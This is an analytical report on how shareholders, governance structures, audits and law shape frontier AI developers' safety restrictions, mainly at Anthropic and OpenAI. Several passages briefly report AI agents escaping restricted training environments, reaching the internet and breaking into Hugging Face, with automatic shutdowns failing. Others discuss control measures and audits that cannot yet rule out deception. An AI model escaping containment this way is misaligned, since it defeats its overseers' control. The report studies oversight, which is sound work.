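Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust by voting together, according to Mowshowitz, who also thinks it looks more like a good general governance body than one devoted to AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The company's board does have a committee on safety and risk, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

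Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people who have less of their own money at stake, although charities also gain from a high share price.

If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, the arrangement ends after a 450-day transition. The Class F and Class E shares then cease to exist, and their holders receive no compensation. The board also splits into three groups with three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The trust keeps its right to choose a majority of the board.

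Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its voting structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The structure also makes an unwelcome merger harder, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes. In an ordinary company, a bidder who thought the board was wasting money on safety could buy the company and replace the directors.

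### OpenAI's foundation and the founders elsewhere

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the business and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation also has a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it controls the company even though its stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

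The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, let OpenAI reorganise only on several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. The company must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

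On paper, these conditions protect safety restrictions better than Anthropic's charter does, since Anthropic's directors have to weigh shareholders' interests even when safety is at stake. The attorneys general can also act if OpenAI breaks its commitments, even though they aren't shareholders. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the conditions took effect, and the foundation's power to overrule the company gives little protection if the same people make both decisions.

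Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta with a much smaller portion of the shares, because his carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public in June 2026 with power concentrated in Elon Musk. None of these companies has an equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Outside shareholders can't override Zuckerberg or Musk on whether to adopt a safety restriction.

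Microsoft and Amazon build models and invest in other developers. Both companies have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, so investors could in principle replace the whole board.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, first made public on 26 October, Anthropic says the market will reward safety, but also that spending on safety has unclear returns and could slow its progress. It also says it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

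Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic had nothing new to sell for six months, most of its revenue would depend on customers staying with models they would normally have replaced.

The cost of computing power is the largest source of pressure. Estimates varied during the autumn because Anthropic left its table of obligations blank in the October filing. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), an amendment on 2 November listed $895.4 billion in obligations, and Anthropic might owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts.

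Anthropic must pay about $69.8 billion in the year after 30 September 2026, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. If sales stopped growing, the first year's payments would slightly exceed its revenue, even before it paid its staff. From late 2027 to 2030, the payments would average roughly $115 billion a year.

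Anthropic cannot cancel many of these contracts and must pay whether or not it uses the computers, but its revenue mostly depends on how much customers use Claude. In one contract, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from the AI business of SpaceX, a competitor, at about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). That monthly payment would have taken more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

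But a six-week delay doesn't put Anthropic in danger of missing a payment. It had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in about $107 billion more. Together, these would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate. The commitments make it much harder to accept a restriction that stops revenue from growing for two or three years, because that would put the company in danger of missing payments.

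Founders' votes don't help with this problem, because a supplier can demand payment whatever the shareholders decide. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns of a greater risk of default if growth is slower than expected. By signing the supply contracts, its leaders limited their own freedom to slow down later, without outside shareholders having to force them.

### The rise on 30 November

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the pretraining delay, and the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock report, puts the gain in the company's value at about $190 billion.

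It is tempting to conclude that investors rewarded caution. Economists test claims like this with an event study, which estimates how much a stock would have moved on a normal day and subtracts that from its actual movement. In the simplest version, the abnormal return on a day is

*R* − (*α* + *βM*)

Here *R* is the stock's return that day and *M* is the market's. *α* is the stock's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and *β* measures how strongly the stock usually responds to the market. Suppose *α* is zero, *β* is 2 (the stock usually moves twice as much as the market) and the market rises 1%. The expected return is then 2%, so if the stock rises 15.9%, its abnormal return is 13.9%. The researcher compares that with the stock's abnormal returns on ordinary days to see whether it is unusually large.

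The method works well when a company has a long price history and there is one surprising piece of news. Anthropic had neither on 30 November. Even when both conditions hold, the method can measure only how investors changed their estimate of a company's value, not whether they were right or whether the public became safer.

Researchers commonly estimate *α* and *β* from a hundred or more trading days, but Anthropic had only five daily close-to-close returns before 30 November. In that time, the stock fell 24% from its first close to its low on 25 November, then rose 24% from that low by the close on 27 November. A large move on 30 November was therefore less remarkable than it would have been for an established company.

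MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, also added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation about strong November sales and reports of a coming announcement on encryption.

The index purchases could have had an unusually large effect on the share price, since only about 6% of the company's shares were available to trade (Asianet Newsable, *ANT Stock's $1.5T Debut Won't Immediately Move The Needle*). But MSCI had announced the addition around the time of the listing, so other investors had time to buy in advance (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*). Shares can also fall when a company joins an index, as SpaceX's did by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July (The Standard, *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile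 post-IPO ride*, 2026).

Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), so careful investors knew most of this when they bought their shares. The new parts were the January date, the warning that the delay might grow, and Amodei's other commitments and proposals.

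The delay is also unlikely to have caused the rise because the rise was so large. At $190 billion, it was about 11 times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

The price is weak evidence that investors didn't react very badly to the announcement. If the announcement had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the day's other news would have had to raise it by almost 29% to produce the same closing price, which seems unlikely. But if the announcement had cut the value by 2%, the other news would have had to raise it by only about 18%, so a small drop in response to the company's caution could easily have gone unnoticed.

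### Prices after earlier incidents and pauses

Share prices can't show how investors reacted to the events that would make the best comparison. Anthropic wasn't listed when it disclosed its break-ins in July, and OpenAI still isn't, so neither had a public share price that could move after the Hugging Face incident or the training pauses that followed.

Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but AI is only part of what they sell. If Google's AI business made up a fifth of Alphabet's value and an incident lowered the value of that business by 5%, Alphabet's shares would fall by 1%, which is an ordinary day's movement.

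Two earlier falls in Alphabet's share price are easier to see. The shares dropped almost 8% on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Just over a year later, they fell more than 4% on the first trading day after a weekend of argument over its Gemini model. Google had suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people because some of the pictures were historically absurd. In both cases, investors seem to have worried that Google was losing to its competitors. The second fall followed a restriction, but the embarrassing pictures that led to the restriction explain the fall at least as well.

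Anthropic's expected value also fell, from about $2 trillion in mid-August to $1.5 trillion in late October. Several developers disclosed incidents during those weeks, which could explain some of the decline, but growth had also slowed and technology shares were falling. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that investors should ask what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow. The risk that misbehavior will limit growth gives investors a financial reason to want some restrictions, though the price history is too short to tell whether many act on it.

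### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders of a listed US company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Under the rules that governed the first votes on generative AI, a small investor needed to have held $2,000 of stock for three years, or $25,000 for one year, to file one. Under those rules, an investor who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing could not file a proposal before late 2027.

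Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if a majority votes for them. Companies can also keep proposals that interfere with ordinary business off the ballot. A demand that a coding agent always run in a sandbox would probably count as interference, so investors tend to ask for reports or new board committees instead.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Approximate support |
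|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on AI and misinformation | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | A tenth |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | A sixth |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | A little under a fifth |

The investment firm Arjuna Capital led the campaign for the misinformation reports. All four proposals failed, and none would have limited what an agent could run or connect to. They reflect some investors' concerns before most of the 2026 incidents were possible, so they don't reliably indicate how those investors would vote on containment today.

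The totals for Meta and Alphabet also understate outside support. Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes at Meta and opposed the report, so the sixth of all votes in favour amounted to more than two fifths of everyone else's. Ordinary investors at Meta supported the report far more than those at Amazon supported a committee, but they could not outvote him.

Meta's record on children's safety is a more expensive example. The Straits Times recounts that the company resisted shareholder activists on the subject for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Those shareholders wanted more protection for users, and Zuckerberg's control of the votes let Meta refuse. We can't tell whether the changes they wanted would have prevented the payment, but listening to outside investors might have protected users better and saved the company money.

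In November 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said they would stop ruling on most of companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the coming proxy season. Boards could exclude proposals with less outside scrutiny, although shareholders could still sue.

### Large investors and cloud partners

Large investors have the most power before they invest. In early November, several told Anthropic that it should go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of $2 trillion, and the offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Their reported reasons included volatile markets, political opposition to data centres and doubts about when other technology companies would profit from AI, but not excessive caution at Anthropic.

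After the listing, investors can still make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by pushing down its share price. To raise another $50 billion, it would have to issue about 470 million shares at $106.45 each, or 625 million at $80. The extra 155 million shares would be a little over 1% of the company. That is a real loss for existing owners, but the founders would keep control because new shares don't dilute the 50.1%. A falling price threatens the leaders of most other companies more, because they can lose votes as well as money.

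Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares without ordinary votes, but they also have influence because they rent computers to Anthropic and sell Claude to their cloud customers. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract.

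A partner that disliked a restriction could therefore promote its own models or buy less from the developer, without using its rights as a shareholder. It could also insist on stricter safeguards, since an AI agent that damages a cloud customer's systems could hurt the cloud company's reputation too. Anthropic warns investors that these partners might favour their own models. That commercial risk exists whether or not safety is involved, so the warning isn't evidence that a partner has pressed Anthropic to drop a restriction.

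### Employees who own shares

The clearest use of informal power came at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no right to reverse the decision, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had no seat on the board. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

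Many of those employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, that the crisis had put in doubt. Some surely also liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. The dispute wasn't about a particular safety restriction, so it isn't evidence that employees would revolt against one. But the board couldn't use its full legal control once the staff and the main supplier of computing power were prepared to leave together.

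OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust share a weakness, which is that employees can leave. If the trust replaced Anthropic's leaders to enforce a long pause, it would need enough skilled people to stay and do the safety work. Employees who had counted on selling valuable shares might leave for a company that was still releasing models.

Existing shareholders have a particular reason to care about Anthropic's share price in December 2026. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German stock report, says that a first ban on selling ends on December 15, after which up to 303 million more shares can be sold. At $106.45 each, they would be worth about $32 billion. Staff can also press for caution, as OpenAI's researchers did over GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

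### Do shareholders cause restrictions to be dropped?

Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI releases a stronger model while Anthropic waits, analysts may decide Anthropic is too slow and too safe, and investors will be angry on its quarterly earnings calls. That is plausible, but investors can't replace Amodei or most of the board, so they would have to persuade the founders or frighten them with a lower share price.

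The timing of past decisions also counts against mainly blaming public shareholders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic, then still private, had dropped an early promise about defining future safety levels. In February 2026, nine months before the listing, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Less than two weeks after the listing, it announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait.

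Private investors could have mattered earlier. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion when it first promised to pause and about $380 billion when it withdrew the promise. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do, and that its board and trust are weak and open to investors' influence. The growth in value fits that argument, but it fits Anthropic's own explanation, competition, just as well. Without evidence that an investor asked for the change, there is no good way to separate investors' influence from competition.

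Investors can also influence a developer's safety commitments without asking for anything. A developer that plans to raise tens of billions of dollars knows that a promise to stop indefinitely will worry potential investors, so it may weaken the promise before anyone complains. In that case, the founders make the decision, but largely because they need capital.

The founders are large shareholders. Each of the seven has about 240 million Anthropic shares, worth around $25 billion at the 30 November close. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which leaves each of them with roughly $5 billion. If a restriction lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would personally lose about $250 million, and the charities would lose about $1 billion from each founder's pledge. Losing $250 million may not matter much to someone with $5 billion, but a founder who hopes to do good with the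 pledged $20 billion could see the charities' loss as a reason to keep the company growing.

OpenAI does not yet have public shareholders. It filed confidentially for a public listing in June, but Altman has since signalled that it won't go ahead while safety risks are mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI is waiting until 2027 for a commercial reason, to see how the market receives other AI companies. By staying private, OpenAI avoids a daily share price and quarterly calls with analysts, but it still has to persuade private investors to pay for its computers.

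## Do companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

Developers have kept many of their voluntary safety promises, especially those that are easy to keep or help sell a product. Outsiders can't tell whether developers have kept others, because the companies have published too little or have since changed the wording. Shareholders and other outsiders learn about a developer's safety restrictions mostly from the developer itself.

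### How researchers score a promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions that follow the original wording. The three indicators for protecting model weights, for example, are whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it gives access only to people whose jobs require it.

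For each indicator, the researchers searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They gave the company a 1 if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and a 0 otherwise. A 0 therefore doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. A company that lets only 20 people access its model weights, but keeps this secret to avoid helping thieves, would get the same 0 as a company that leaves its weights on a shared drive.

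Anthropic got a 0 for limiting access to its model weights. In 2026 it said it had reduced the number of accounts with access, so it would probably get a 1 today. But the reduction also suggests that too many accounts had access before and that the 0 was fair.

The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed only in July 2024 and so had less time to publish anything.

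OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, which is too small a difference to mean much. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. That is only about halfway between perfect agreement and the roughly 50% expected if each had given a 1 at random about half the time. The whole group then discussed the differences and settled them. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be explained by such scoring differences.

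Companies scored highest on the promise to watermark or otherwise identify AI-generated sound and images. The average was 92%, but half of the companies got their points automatically because they made no such models. The other half averaged about 84%, still the highest figure for any commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study gives that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, a difference that would result from giving Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks instead of no points. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

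All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which a company has to do anyway to sell a model. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to market forces. None had met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, which brings in no obvious revenue. Rewards for finding flaws are an exception to the pattern, since they are cheap and protect the company too. Overall, though, the results fit the idea that developers most reliably keep promises to do what they would have done anyway.

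None of the 30 indicators covers limits on running code or using the internet, because the companies' promises to the White House included no such limits. The closest promise is about red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Companies agreed to pay attention to several dangers, including what a model can do with tools and whether it can copy itself. A company could keep this promise and still give its model every tool it had tested. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered the whole list of dangers.

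The scores are now two years out of date. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments. Leading developers have since published much fuller safety frameworks, partly because laws have begun to require them. There is more to check than in 2024, but developers have also changed some of their promises.

### Broken, rewritten and vague promises

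OpenAI broke one of its own safety rules in September 2026. Its August rules expected staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert was false, but after a model got online on 20 September, they took about two and a half hours to pause it. The breach looks accidental, since the automatic shutdown had also failed. Outsiders can identify it only because OpenAI published both the 30-minute limit and an account of the incident.

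Anthropic changed a promise before the time came to keep it. In September 2023, it sorted models into safety levels and promised to define the fourth level by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level protections, and Obsolete found that Anthropic hadn't met the original promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

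Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would put a model in the fourth level. But the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to that level, and the new policy didn't include those. Anthropic left the removal of this promise out of the main list of changes on its website, but discussed it in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

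So Anthropic passes if a researcher scores it against the policy in force in May 2025, but fails if scored against its 2023 policy. Companies should be able to correct a rule they wrote before they understood the problem. But if every rewritten promise counts as kept, a company could get a perfect record by editing its policy shortly before each deadline. A fairer method would score the latest version and separately record every promise the company had weakened, with the date and the reason. That record would include Anthropic's promise to pause, which it withdrew in February 2026.

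Some promises are so vague that a company could hardly break them. In the seventh White House commitment, companies agreed to advance privacy, protect children and work to manage AI's risks, among other things. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. They had decided to give credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also acting against the commitment. They came to doubt whether commitments this broad mean anything.

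A promise to use "appropriate sandboxing" would have the same flaw. A developer could instead promise that no agent in training can send a request to a live website, and that it will publicly report any breach within 30 days. Outsiders would still depend on the developer to report breaches, but it would be clear what counted as one.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the two areas closest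 to safety restrictions.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

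Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The experts graded companies against the experts' own idea of good practice rather than the companies' promises, so a developer that promised nothing and did nothing would get an F without having broken its word. But they also looked at broken and weakened promises, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

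A badly graded company could reasonably object that the experts mostly saw what it chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. A company could also object to indicators that give credit for answering the institute's own survey, or for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A developer might reject that call and still run excellent sandboxes. The experts also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much any one practice counted.

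No indicator is specifically about code execution or internet access. The closest is "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions", which covers whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally. SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of safety frameworks, developed another indicator, "Risk Treatment", which covers containment and many other safeguards as a company's framework describes them.

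A developer therefore has little to gain in this index from better containment. Internal controls are one of four indicators in one of six areas. If the experts weighted everything equally, going from the worst possible mark to an A on that indicator would raise a company's overall score by about 0.17 points out of 4.3, enough to move OpenAI back up to a C+.

The index also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet from a restricted training environment on 26 May, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed it, and the experts ranked the company first for risk assessment. More careful grading wouldn't have revealed the incident. Even full access to Anthropic's incident reports wouldn't have revealed its January break-in, because Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

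### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has seen much more than the public documents. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, as part of a trial described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models.

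METR has also reviewed the risk reports Anthropic writes about itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions, on a subject where people are known to misjudge themselves. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. Its only source was Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't remove anything.

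The next review went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. This time Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing parts mattered.

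METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is a combined benchmark score that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

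METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is far above METR's estimate for the company as a whole, which is a good reason not to rely on staff surveys.

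Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says this forces the public to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

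Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real safety concern. But a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same reasons, and readers can't see what Anthropic removed. The best evidence of good faith is that METR published an unwelcome conclusion two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A company mainly trying to protect its share price would probably have fought harder to stop publication.

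### What the August report left out

On the same day, METR published a second review, comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

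The public sentence was true of that indicator, but readers would probably not have realized that the company was 1.5% away from the threshold. Because the uncertainty was so large, "about two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

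In Anthropic's defence, it did admit in the public version that it had become less sure of its assessment, because its tests were getting too easy to measure further progress (Benzinga (2026)). METR's estimate of two also doesn't prove the August sentence wrong, because METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared research done with AI to the same research done without it.

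The difference between "about two" and "not yet two" matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

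Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had been preparing its own analysis and had already warned investors. Either way, a company that decides for itself when it has reached a threshold can delay its obligations by describing its progress modestly, without saying anything false, and outsiders who see only the public report can't tell.

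### How could anyone check a pause?

A pause is even harder to check from outside than a risk report, because the company is promising not to do something. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model, techtrenches.dev complained that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, which is a fair criticism of the public evidence. An outsider with access like METR's could check such a claim much better, but METR's own assessment had ended on 29 October, before Anthropic announced the delay.

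To confirm that no big run has started, such a person could look at how the company is using its chips, since pretraining a frontier model occupies many of them for a long time. METR had data on pretraining and on the computing power each kind of training used, and it learned when three unreleased models had finished training. To confirm that the run is late, they would need a copy of the schedule from before the announcement. A developer could give its evaluator a dated plan every few months with almost no effort.

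It is harder to check that the work still going on during a pause is small. A developer could run many modest experiments and learn much of what it would have learned from the big run. Anthropic's 14-day wait raises a similar problem, because some projects serve both safety and capabilities. An evaluator would have to read a sample of the projects and judge what they were for.

Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. McCandlish said this would be separate from METR's autumn review. An evaluator with year-round access can watch a pause as it happens instead of reconstructing it later. But the company chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them. For a pause, their most useful right would be to tell the public at any time, without asking permission, whether the company is keeping to it. A yes or no answer wouldn't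 help a competitor train a better model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of auditors who depend less on the goodwill of the companies they inspect. Auditors would need accreditation, and a separate body would check their work and could revoke it, much as the US accounting oversight board does with the firms that audit listed companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Many of these researchers work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, so they have an interest in expanding this work, though the proposed safeguards would also restrict their own organisations.

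They also warn that an audit can go out of date within days. For example, an auditor who had approved OpenAI's repairs on 5 July would have been wrong by 8 July, when OpenAI's agents were online again. The proposal therefore combines occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and a new review after any serious incident or major release.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an audit can be trusted. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth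 levels aren't feasible yet. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company was deceiving them about something important.

Something like the second level would probably be enough to check Anthropic's six-week delay. More people suspect that the original date was never firm than that the company was training a model in a secret data centre, which few believe. Internal schedules and interviews could settle whether the date was firm.

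In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint pause, on condition that all the leading companies, including those in China, stopped together and could verify that the others had. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Each company would also have a strong reason to cheat if it thought it could get away with it, so its rivals would want proof that it had no hidden training run. Auditors can't yet rule out that kind of deception.

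## Could law, liability or agreements change the incentives?

A developer can drop a voluntary promise once it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A law can make developers pay for harm to outsiders, so that skipping a restriction costs them more. It can also impose a restriction on every developer at once, so that none loses customers to a less careful rival. The laws in place in December 2026 do a little of the first and very little of the second.

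### What the law requires

| Measure | Status | What large developers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
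| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Set up four layers of controls and audits | None |

None of these measures requires a sandbox or bans live internet access. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it obliges developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A code of practice from July 2025 suggests safeguards, such as filtering the training data or limiting early access to vetted users, but leaves the choice to the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.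 Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. So a particular restriction can become compulsory in Europe, but only after officials have found a problem.

The fines are large enough to affect developers' decisions. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the full fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. A 10% chance of that fine would cost it $150 million on average, more than many of its product safeguards are likely to cost.

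The Act is weaker on accidents inside a company because it exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the Act probably did not cover them.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the EU rules also help by raising the minimum standard for competing developers at the same time. A company that wants European customers can't undercut its rivals by skipping the required tests.

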